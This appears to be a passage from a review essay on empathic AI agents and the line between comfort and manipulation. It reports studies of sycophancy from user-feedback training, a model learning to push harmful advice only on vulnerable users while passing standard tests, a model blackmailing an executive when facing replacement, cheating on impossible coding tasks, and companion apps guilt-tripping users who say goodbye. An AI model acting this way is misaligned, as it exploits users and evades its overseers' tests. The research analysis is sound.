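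new odds of the false reply = old odds × exp(difference in reward / *β*)

Suppose the original model gives the false reply 5% of the time. With *w* = 0.2, the share changes as follows:

| Penalty *β* | Odds multiplied by | Share of false replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 0.02 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 55 | 74% |
| 0.005 | 2,981 | 99% |

With *w* = 0.5, the same optimisation works in the user's favour. Even at *β* = 0.1, the false reply's share falls below 0.2%.

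In this example, neither the model nor the developer needs to intend deception. The false reply gets the higher rating because the user rates it tonight, before she finds out what she will lose by leaving. An operator who rewarded longer conversations instead of approval could create a similar problem, since the most honest reply might be to suggest that she go to bed, which would end the conversation.

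### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it was validating doubts, "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Such replies could be especially harmful to someone with a half-written resignation letter.

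The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is like lowering *w* in the example, although OpenAI published no weights and did not blame the ratings alone. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

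OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on user approval, the same kind of evidence that had helped to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a release.

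### Learning whom to manipulate

The GPT-4o update seems to have made the model more agreeable in general. A model that can tell users apart could earn more reward by being agreeable only with those who approve of it. Suppose a second user asks the same question about her contract but dislikes being humoured, and would give the false reply only 0.5 for approval. With *w* = 0.2, the false reply would score 0.40 with her and the true one 0.68. The policy with the highest reward would tell her the truth and mislead the first user.

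Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can produce this kind of selectivity. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over several rounds, they trained the model towards the replies rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down.

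In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of users so that most were independent-minded and gave sensible ratings, while a minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the background information did not say outright that the user was gullible.

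Here the training led the language model to use its model of the user for manipulation, although nobody had designed it to. The manipulation was also hard to detect, because when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies, with mixed results. They first added safety examples to the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired with an assistant that booked tickets. Instead of learning to say that a failed booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the assistant learned to talk users out of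 the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

When Williams and colleagues let the model reason privately before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning and note that such text may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, so reading it did not settle what the model was trying to do.

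The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and some of their ratings were deliberately extreme. The GPT-4o update partly addresses this weakness, because OpenAI trained that model on real users' ratings and it became more sycophantic. The update doesn't show that the model targeted particular people. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model.

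Preference training can also make empathic replies more useful. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied replies that offer warmth instead of the help a user asked for. For example, someone who has just lost her job and has two months of savings asks what to do first, and the chatbot tells her to take time to process it and lean on her friends. To detect such replies, raters ignore the purely supportive sentences and check whether the rest contains a useful answer.

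Ariel and Laban compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model, at different stages of training. When users were distressed and faced a practical constraint, 52.3% of replies failed the test after supervised fine-tuning, but only 13.8% did after direct preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation, which PRISMA also uses, can therefore teach a model to offer substance as well as sympathy, if the preferred examples do so.

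The test does not check whether a reply is honest or free of flattery. In one part of the study, 35.0% of replies were sycophantic, but only 7.5% substituted warmth for help. A chatbot could praise a user's resignation letter and still pass by giving her clear instructions for sending it.

### Emotion representations inside the model

If the same internal process produced both comfort and manipulation, it would be hard to train a model to do one without the other. Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for such processes in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is a vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents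 the emotion.

These vectors respond to meaning, not just emotional words. For example, when a user mentions taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to dangerous levels. The vectors also track the emotions of users and fictional characters. They do not show that the model feels anything.

Researchers can test what a vector does by steering, which means adding it to the model's activity while the model writes. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher. In one test, a user believes her paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained why coincidences can look like predictions. When steered towards "loving", it called her art a "profound gift" and suggested painting "sunrise after storms"; when steered away, it rejected her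 belief more bluntly.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that the same "loving" vector becomes active before and during an empathic reply to a user who says that everything is terrible. Kind and sycophantic replies therefore seem to share at least one internal cause.

Other harmful behaviour has different causes. Sofroniew and colleagues gave an earlier version of the model a test in which it plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced. The assistant discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair, and can use this to blackmail him. Without steering, it did so 22% of the time. The table compares the effects of three vectors on the two behaviours:

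| Vector turned up | Sycophancy | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Rises | Falls, from 22% to 0% in one test |
| Happy | Rises | Falls |
| Desperate | Mixed | Rises, from 22% to 72% in one test |

Steering the model toward calm makes it more likely to flatter a user and less likely to threaten someone, so no single setting of these vectors prevents both. Blackmail is also coercion rather than manipulation in the sense used here. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test what happens when an operator wants the model to exploit a user's distress, which is the case that matters most for an empathic chatbot. In their closest example, Claude was asked to increase spending among young, poorer players of a mobile game. The "angry" vector was active while Claude considered the request, and Claude refused.

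Warmth does not always lead to flattery, even though the two share a cause. Sofroniew and colleagues compared how Claude responded, before and after its later stages of training, to a user who had stopped talking to most people and said that only the AI understood. The earlier version raised a concern about isolation but also said that it was honoured and spoke of "our special connection". The later version called the isolation a warning sign. Training had made the reply more candid, while the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors, which are representations associated with care, were highly active in both versions.

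These findings come from one model, and steering can push a model into states it would rarely enter otherwise. Studies of open models support the narrower claim that emotion representations affect output. *Emotions Where Art Thou* reports that steering changes how three models classify emotions in text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along a line from joy to anger shifted the tone of a model's writing, although the angry text was mostly incoherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) had only partial success. Its vectors separated emotions but did not arrange them by valence.

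Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's emotion vectors while it is in use. This could help detect desperation, which can affect behaviour without showing in the text. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, raising the "desperate" vector from low to high increased cheating from about 5% to 70%, sometimes with no sign of emotion in the model's writing. Monitoring the "loving" vector would be less useful, because it would respond to honest comfort as well as to flattery.

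## What empathic agents achieve in conversation with people

The user with the resignation letter might find a warm reply compassionate, feel calmer for an hour and still be lonelier a month later. Researchers measure these outcomes in different ways. Perceived empathy is how empathic a reply seems to its recipient or an outsider. Felt support is whether the recipient feels heard, comforted or cared for. Well-being covers longer-lasting outcomes, such as loneliness and relationships with other people. Dependence is how much someone comes to need the agent, and time spent is how long they use it. Time spent is the easiest for operators to measure, and many earn money from it. A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others.

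### A formal definition of empathy

Researchers can't compare agents well if they each define empathy differently. Brännström, Wester and Nieves (2024), in *A formal understanding of computational empathy in interactive agents*, found no agreed formal definition and no tool for assessing how empathic a chatbot is. They reviewed the literature, analysed recent agents for health and well-being, and built an ontology of empathy, which is a formal description of the kinds of things involved, how they are related, and what conditions something must meet to count as each kind.

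They wrote their ontology in Web Ontology Language (OWL), which lets a program called a reasoner apply definitions to recorded facts. In a much simplified example, an ontology might define an empathic reply as one that responds to an emotion the user has expressed. If someone recorded that the user expressed shame and that the reply addressed it, the reasoner would classify the reply as empathic. If the definition also required the agent to know what caused the emotion, someone would also have to record that the agent knew this.

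Brännström and colleagues used their ontology to assess two chatbots, the companion app Replika and the mental health app Wysa, in a controlled user study. They concluded that the ontology captures necessary conditions for empathy in such agents and can help explain why people's perceptions of an agent's empathy change over time. The second use seems valuable because a list of conditions, unlike a falling rating, can show which condition a chatbot no longer meets.

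Necessary conditions for empathy can rule an agent out, but an agent that meets all of them may still lack something empathy requires, and it may also be dishonest. OWL treats an unrecorded fact as unknown rather than false, so if the records leave out how the operator makes money, a reasoner cannot conclude whether the agent has a hidden aim. A checklist of such conditions can detect false comfort or concealment only if someone writes conditions for them and supplies the facts.

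Brännström and colleagues suggest that an agent could use the ontology to evaluate its own empathic performance. A recruiter who wants the user to resign tonight could have his chatbot run the same evaluation and rewrite each message until it passed.

### Outsiders' ratings of AI and human replies

Most comparisons of AI and human empathy use ratings instead of formal conditions. For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. They collected replies from GPT-4 and people, and asked 556 raters in four experiments to score pairs of replies for compassion on a five-point scale.

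In the first two experiments, the human replies came from members of the public. Ten people had written replies, and the researchers kept those of the five they judged most compassionate. In the other two, the writers were volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4 scored higher every time:

| Experiment | Raters | Human writers | AI's lead, author hidden | AI's lead, author shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
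| 1 | 54 | Selected members of the public | 0.58 | Not tested |
| 2 | 197 | Selected members of the public | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis-line volunteers | Not tested | 0.50 |

The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. Raters also tended to think the AI reply handled the situation better. In the third experiment, they chose the AI reply for 74% of the accounts when they did not know who had written the replies, and for 62% when they did.

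The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds. The volunteers normally help callers by phone, where they can ask questions and use their tone of voice, but here each wrote a single reply to an invented stranger. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected members of the public, so the volunteers' training gave no visible advantage in this task.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers eight studies that measured empathy in medical advice. In most of them, language models did as well as doctors or better, and one found no significant difference. In the best-known study, clinicians rated answers to 195 questions from an online forum. They judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. However, ChatGPT's answers were much longer, and doctors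 who answer strangers on a forum have little time to express empathy. In another study, 64 patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy on average and the doctors' answers 2.70.

These results show that language models can write text that outsiders recognise as empathic, but not that the replies would comfort someone whose father had just died.

### What recipients feel

Recipients' own reports are better evidence of felt support. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation in their own lives and gave each a reply from a person or an AI. The AI replies made people feel more heard and better understood than the human replies did, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from an AI. When replies were labelled accurately, people felt about equally heard by either source because the two effects roughly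 cancelled out.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) added a choice between human and AI replies. Participants in four studies chose which they wanted for each situation, and always knew which they were getting. In the first three studies, they imagined themselves in situations written by the researchers. In the fourth, they described six situations of their own and received replies to up to two of them about eight hours later. The last column below gives the AI's lead in ratings of felt support on a seven-point scale. In the first study, that score also includes ratings of empathy.

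| Study | Participants who chose | Human writers | Chose the human reply | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected members of the public and crisis volunteers | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Members of the public | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People preferred to hear from a human but felt more heard by the AI. The preference was moderate, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies usually chose the AI. The AI's lead was small when the human writers were good or the situations were real. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, finds the same general pattern and adds that people may prefer human empathy even if they have to wait for it.

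The fourth study is the most realistic, but its ratings are not a clean comparison of the two sources. Each person had sent some situations to a human and others to the AI, and the researchers then picked one of each. People may have sent the human the situations in which they were hardest to comfort.

Participants in all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies also rated the AI as putting in more effort than the human responders, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more heard they felt. Among people, effort is a fairly reliable sign of care because it takes time and attention. A language model can produce a long, detailed reply almost effortlessly, so users who take the detail as a sign of care are relying on a cue that is unreliable for AI replies. An operator could exploit this without making any false statements. The AI did not reliably outscore good human writers on how connected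 participants felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o wrote all these replies. Newer models may well write better ones, but the participants' preference for a human does not seem to have depended on how good the text was.

### The effect of an AI label

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how people's response to a reply depends on whether they think a human or an AI wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote every reply to the participants' emotional situations, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. People who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across different language models, reply lengths and delays. Participants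 also found a reply less empathic when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. A machine that lacks feelings can still describe a problem accurately, but its claim to share someone's pain is probably false. So at least part of the label effect looks like reasonable scepticism rather than prejudice against machines.

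Prejudice against AI may also affect how empathic people find its advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human using AI. They rated the "human" advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than the "AI" advice. Advice labelled as coming from a human using AI was rated no more empathic than the "AI" advice, although a human who uses AI can still care about the patient. Participants also rated both kinds of AI-labelled advice as less reliable than the "human" advice, although reliability has little to do with feelings.

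The label effect gives operators a reason to deceive users. If the same words comfort people more when they believe a human wrote them, an operator can raise its ratings for felt support by hiding the AI's role. This would be concealment in the sense used earlier, since recipients in these studies responded differently once they knew an AI had written the replies. A study that doesn't tell participants who wrote the replies may therefore overestimate how comforting an honest service would be.

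### Weeks of use

To find out whether an agent improves people's lives, researchers need to look beyond single replies, follow its users over time, and compare them with similar people who did something else.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat by text with a companion chatbot or play text-based word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed four surveys and gave interviews on the first and last days. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships.

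This should reassure people who fear that brief daily use quickly damages friendships, but it does not rule out small effects. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Ten minutes a day is also much less than the hours a devoted user may spend.

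The average may also hide differences between people. Participants with a stronger desire for social connection tended to attribute more human qualities to the chatbot, and those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more. This pattern is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign people to see the chatbot as human. Still, it suggests that the people who most want company are the most likely to be affected.

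*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. It followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

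An early version of the paper reported several effects of these conditions, but the revised analysis found none that was statistically significant. With about 327 people per interface type, the trial had a good chance of detecting average differences of around 0.2 standard deviations, so a more expressive voice probably does not have a large effect on the average user within a month. The trial cannot show whether using a chatbot at all is good or bad for people, because everyone in it used one.

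Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This could mean that heavy use makes people lonelier and more dependent, that people who are already struggling use chatbots more, or both. The trial can't separate these explanations because participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required.

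Evidence from shorter studies is more favourable. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of their datasets, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. People can feel less lonely after a conversation and still be as lonely as before at the end of a month. Neither of the longer trials tested a treatment for a mental illness, so their results should not count against chatbots designed for that purpose.

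Time spent is a poor measure of well-being for operators to use, because in these results the users who spend the most time talking to an agent are, on average, doing worst.

### When the user says goodbye

Companies whose apps earn money from attention have a reason to keep users talking after they want to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore use a goodbye to detect that a user, often an engaged one, is about to leave.

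The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the companion's answer, and repeated this for 200 conversations per app. The shares of answers they considered manipulative were:

- PolyBuzz: 59.0%
- Talkie: 57.0%
- Replika: 31.0%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
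- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish: 0%

The average for the first five is 37.4%. This excludes Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, which had no paid extras at the time. The paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", but they came from simulated users talking to real apps.

Some of the answers are plainly manipulative, such as one in which the companion says it exists only for the user and begs her to stay. Others are milder. The most common category, 34% of the manipulative answers, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, and a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without meaning any harm. But even without this category, about a quarter of the five apps' answers would still count as manipulative. Another complication is that the researchers talked to popular characters on three of the apps, and some users may want a possessive character as part of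 a story.

To test whether such answers work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Participants then said goodbye, and Jessie gave a scripted answer. They knew they could then leave or continue for as long as they liked, but the researchers stopped anyone still talking after ten more minutes. The table shows what happened after Jessie's answer, on average.

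| Jessie's answer | Seconds before leaving | Further messages | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 17 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids her to go | 63 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Complains that she is leaving without answering | 55 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Says that she is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Says that it needs her and begs her to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 10 |

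Every manipulative answer kept people significantly longer than the friendly goodbye. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" is the increase in messages after the most effective answer. It sounds larger than it is because people who received a friendly goodbye sent hardly any messages. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds, which is little time for one person on one evening but could be worth a lot to a company with millions of users.

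### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues expected curiosity to be the main reason, but also tested anger, guilt and enjoyment. After the conversation, participants rated how they had felt when reading Jessie's answer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five manipulative answers, but not why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

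The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message after first saying they wanted to leave. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Some were annoyed, and one told the companion, Jessie, as it begged, that it was about to stop existing. But 43% replied politely, and more than half did so when Jessie begged them to stay. One person reassured Jessie that it had "been more than enough". People were following the manners they would use with a human, which kept them in a conversation they were trying to end.

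The evidence about curiosity is fairly strong. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale compared with a friendly goodbye, and left enjoyment almost unchanged. The evidence about guilt is weaker because, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge, participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes and had no reason to feel responsible for it. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year might react very differently if it said it needed them.

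The hint also makes it harder to blame empathy for manipulation, because it shows that an agent can manipulate people with very little computational empathy. It was the most effective answer, yet it used no information about the user, and Jessie did not need to infer what the user felt. Having more time to get to know the user did not measurably help either, since the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. The promise was empty, because the researchers had scripted the sentence and Jessie had not been holding anything back. An agent with a user model might make the tactic more effective, for example by hinting at something it knows the user worries about, but the experiments did not test this.

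Flourish, a companion app designed for emotional support, did not try to keep the user from leaving in any of its 200 conversations. This is only one app, tested at one point in a conversation, but it suggests that emotional support can be separated from this kind of manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the other companies had instructed their models to discourage users from leaving or whether training had produced the behaviour.

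Users' reactions may lead companies to drop the crudest tactics but keep the hint. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of Jessie's answers and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 for a neutral goodbye, 74 when Jessie forbade the user to leave and 70 when it begged the user to stay. The hint averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. Participants did rate the hint as more manipulative, so they seem to have noticed the tactic without minding it enough to leave.

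### What a manipulative agent would also score well on

The recruiter's chatbot could do well on users' own ratings as well as on EPITOME, the scoring scheme for empathic replies. Until it pushed too hard, its ratings for perceived empathy and felt support would be about as high as an honest chatbot's, because the user would judge its replies before she knew how it would use her trust.

Branch and Covaci (2026), in *Who Cares?*, describe less sinister cases. They told GPT-5.2 to answer the same requests in either a warm or a purely procedural style. In one example, a person asks a public service chatbot why an authority has rejected an application. The warm version says it is sorry and offers to work through the problem together. Branch and Covaci point out that the chatbot then seems to be on the applicant's side, although it represents the authority. In another example, a person in crisis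 asks the chatbot to stay, and it answers that it can. A rating taken right afterwards would capture the comfort, but not what happens if the person comes back the next day expecting someone who remembers. The examples are invented, and Branch and Covaci did not test how users respond.

Loneliness scores are harder to fake, but an agent could still improve them in a harmful way. If it became a user's main company and discouraged her from calling her friends, she might report feeling less lonely for as long as she kept using it. Also measuring contact with other people, as Fang and colleagues did, would help detect this.

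Measuring dependence and time spent can help detect manipulation that relies on prolonged use, but not manipulation that takes a single conversation. An operator who bills by the hour would want both to rise, so high figures are a reason to look more closely. But a recruiter's chatbot could talk a user into resigning from her job within ten minutes and never hear from her again, and it would look better on both measures than a therapist who saw her every week. Long use doesn't prove manipulation either, since people also spend time on things that help them. Time spent after a user has said she wants to stop is more informative, especially if she enjoys the extra conversation no more than an ordinary goodbye.

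The label experiments suggest a more direct test. Rubin and colleagues kept the replies fixed and changed only who people thought had written them. Researchers could also keep the replies fixed but tell some users that the company earns more the longer they talk, or that it receives a fee if they resign. If those users still felt supported and made the same choices as the others, the comfort would not depend on concealment. If the effect disappeared, a high empathy score would partly measure how well the agent had hidden its purpose.

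## When an appeal to emotion is a good argument

The companion Jessie appealed to pity when it told the user that it needed her and begged her to stay. This was a bad argument because Jessie was a scripted program that would not suffer if she left. The same words could be a good reason to stay if they came from a friend who had just received terrible news. A test that distinguished such cases would draw at least part of the line between empathy and manipulation, since an agent could appeal to emotions whenever the appeal passed the test.

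Logicians have often treated emotional appeals as fallacies (arguments that look sound but are not) or as distractions from argument. *Appeal to the Angry Emotions* (Brinton, 1988) traces this attitude back to at least a 1662 logic book and argues that it is a mistake.

### Good grounds for anger

Emotions usually rest on beliefs. Aristotle held, for example, that people feel pity when they believe something bad has happened to someone who did not deserve it. Evidence for those beliefs is therefore also a reason to feel pity. Brinton calls giving such reasons "pathotic argument", after the Greek word for emotion. He concentrates on indignation, a painful desire for redress when someone has deliberately injured a person who did not deserve it.

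In an argument for indignation, the reasons must justify the emotion if they are true, and the strength of the emotion must suit the reasons. As with any argument, one can also ask whether the reasons are true.

Brinton applies this to two speeches. In 1846, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in America, told a British audience that he wanted condemnation to "blaze down" on the slaveholder from every direction. Almost the whole speech describes the cruelty of slavery, which plainly warranted indignation. Douglass had documents for some of his claims and could have found them for others.

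The other speaker is Cleon, who urged the Athenians to kill every adult man in Mytilene, a city that had revolted against them. He argued that Athens had treated the Mytilenians well and that they had joined its enemies without provocation. An Athenian might have agreed that this justified anger but doubted that it justified so much anger. Brinton treats whether the anger justifies the action as a further question, because even well-grounded anger may not make it right to kill all of a city's men.

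The user with the resignation letter also has good reason to be angry. A recruiter's chatbot could remind her of the humiliation and pass both tests. The weak point in its argument would be the inference that because she is angry, she should resign tonight.

It is hard to say how much anger a given injury warrants. Brinton compares such judgments to art criticism, which is inexact but not arbitrary. *Shaming into Argumentation* (2006) discusses Brinton's later suggestion that vivid language is appropriate if it makes people feel what they would have felt as first-hand observers. The user was in the room, so a chatbot that retold the scene as worse than it was would fail this test.

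### Pity, fear and loaded words

Walton (1992), in *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, similarly holds that some appeals to pity and fear are reasonable and others are manipulative, depending on the context. For example, a student whose father has just died has a good reason to ask for more time to finish an essay, but not for a higher mark. Fear of burglars is a good reason to buy a lock if break-ins are frequent on the street, but a poor one if there have been none for years.

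*The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language* (Macagno and Walton, 2010) examines single words that lead a listener to a value judgment, such as "traitor". Suppose somebody argues that Bob is a traitor because he betrayed his friends' trust, and that nobody should trust him because traitors are bad and dangerous to trust. A listener can ask whether Bob really betrayed anyone, whether "traitor" is the right word for what he did, and whether it follows that nobody should trust him.

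Macagno and Walton conclude that emotive language is often reasonable, and necessary when people argue about values, but that listeners must be free to question it. It becomes fallacious when it gets in the way of critical questions or hides the need for them. For example, calling Bob "a bloody criminal" without mentioning a crime may make listeners too angry to notice that nobody has shown what he did. Speakers can also steer a judgment by choosing which details to include. "A tree is being cut down" and "a mean old man is cutting down that nice shady tree" may describe the same event.

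In later work, Macagno and Walton (2019) explain that emotive words can manipulate through what they presuppose. A listener who doesn't challenge such a word may be committed to claims that nobody has argued for. For instance, if a user describes one meeting with her boss and a chatbot calls him a bully, it suggests that he often behaves this way. The chatbot could instead ask whether he has done it before. If it tells her that only a doormat would go back, it makes disagreeing harder, because any objection would make her look weak.

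Emotion can also discourage questions before an argument begins. *Informal Logic* (2008), a textbook by Walton, describes speakers who build a personal bond with their audience, inviting listeners to trust them and "suspend the queries and criticisms" of ordinary reasoned discussion. This is a particular risk with companion chatbots. After weeks of comforting someone, an agent might get them to accept a weak argument without using any emotional words, and someone analyzing that message alone would find nothing wrong with it.

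### How much emotion persuades

If emotional wording reliably overrode people's judgment, there would be a case for banning it even when the emotion was justified. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) tested how emotional wording affects convincingness, using 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but one was more emotional. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the calm one to be more emotional. Each pair then had four versions: the original, two with one argument rewritten, and one with both rewritten.

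Five people judged which argument in each of the 1,000 resulting pairs they found more convincing and which aroused stronger emotions, with ties allowed. The rewriting mostly worked as intended. The judges' answers confirmed that it changed the emotional intensity, and in a separate check of 50 rewritten arguments, raters scored their similarity in content to the originals at 4.5 out of 5.

The verdict on which argument was more convincing stayed the same in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In the three sets of parliamentary speeches, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online debate site, it helped and hurt about equally often. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics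 require factual evidence.

The study concludes that emotion, when it matters, helps more often than it hurts. This is true of the parliamentary speeches but barely true overall. Averaged across the five equally sized sets, emotion helps more often than it hurts by less than 2 percentage points.

Even that lead may not be due to emotion, because people sometimes change their minds for no particular reason and the scoring doesn't allow for this. Any later change counted as emotion helping if the judge had first preferred the emotional argument, and as emotion hurting if she had first preferred the calm one. So if the parliamentary judges tended to prefer the emotional speeches at first, their inconsistency alone could make emotion look helpful.

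Finding an argument convincing is also different from acting on it. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Britain and the EU talk for three minutes to an agent raising money for wildlife, then decide how much of an imaginary €10 to donate. The agent ran on GPT-4o and had one of eight personalities, each combining three traits: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The emotional agents told personal stories, while the rational ones gave statistics.

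Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities, or between emotional and rational agents. Pessimistic agents received slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations.

The effects on how people felt were much clearer. The agent's personality explained about 18% of the variation in how pleasant participants' feelings were, and those who talked to pessimistic agents felt worse and less in control. They also found these agents less trustworthy and less competent. Participants found rational agents more competent than emotional ones.

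Genç and colleagues warn that pessimistic agents could exploit bad moods, which they call an "affective dark pattern". They suggest that participants may have donated to cheer themselves up, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in donations is doubtful, and participants who felt better gave more, not less. That fits the explanation only if giving improved their mood, which is possible because they rated their feelings after donating. They also rated the agent after donating, which makes it hard to interpret the finding that people who trusted it gave more. Some may have decided to give and then rated the agent in a way that justified their decision.

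The experiment is also only weak evidence that emotional and rational appeals work equally well. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked to a pessimistic agent with a rational style recognised the style as rational, and a grim statistic can also appeal to emotion.

By Brinton's standard, all eight agents made bad arguments, because the charity was fictional and the researchers had told every agent to invent realistic data and stories. An appeal about an invented dying animal might raise as much as an appeal about a real one, so the size of a donation doesn't show whether the appeal was justified.

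### Scoring whether an appeal is justified

Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, tried to measure justification directly. They derive two definitions from the philosophical literature, each of which gives a necessary condition:

- An emotional appeal is justified only if the argument's premises justify its conclusion.
- An emotional appeal is justified only if the premises justify the emotion.

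An appeal to emotion can call up a justified emotion without justifying its conclusion. For example, a description of families who lost their homes in a flood justifies pity, but it does not by itself show that the mayor should resign.

In their study, annotators saw a topic, an argument and a context. The argument was a claim in emotional language, and the context was a passage of information for judging it. Annotators named the main emotion and rated its strength. They then scored four criteria, the first of which corresponds to the first definition and the other three to the second:

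- Logical support is how far the context supports or opposes the argument, from −3 to 3.
- Fit is whether this type of emotion suits the situation, from 1 to 5. Fear suits a danger, for example, but pity does not suit a happy event.
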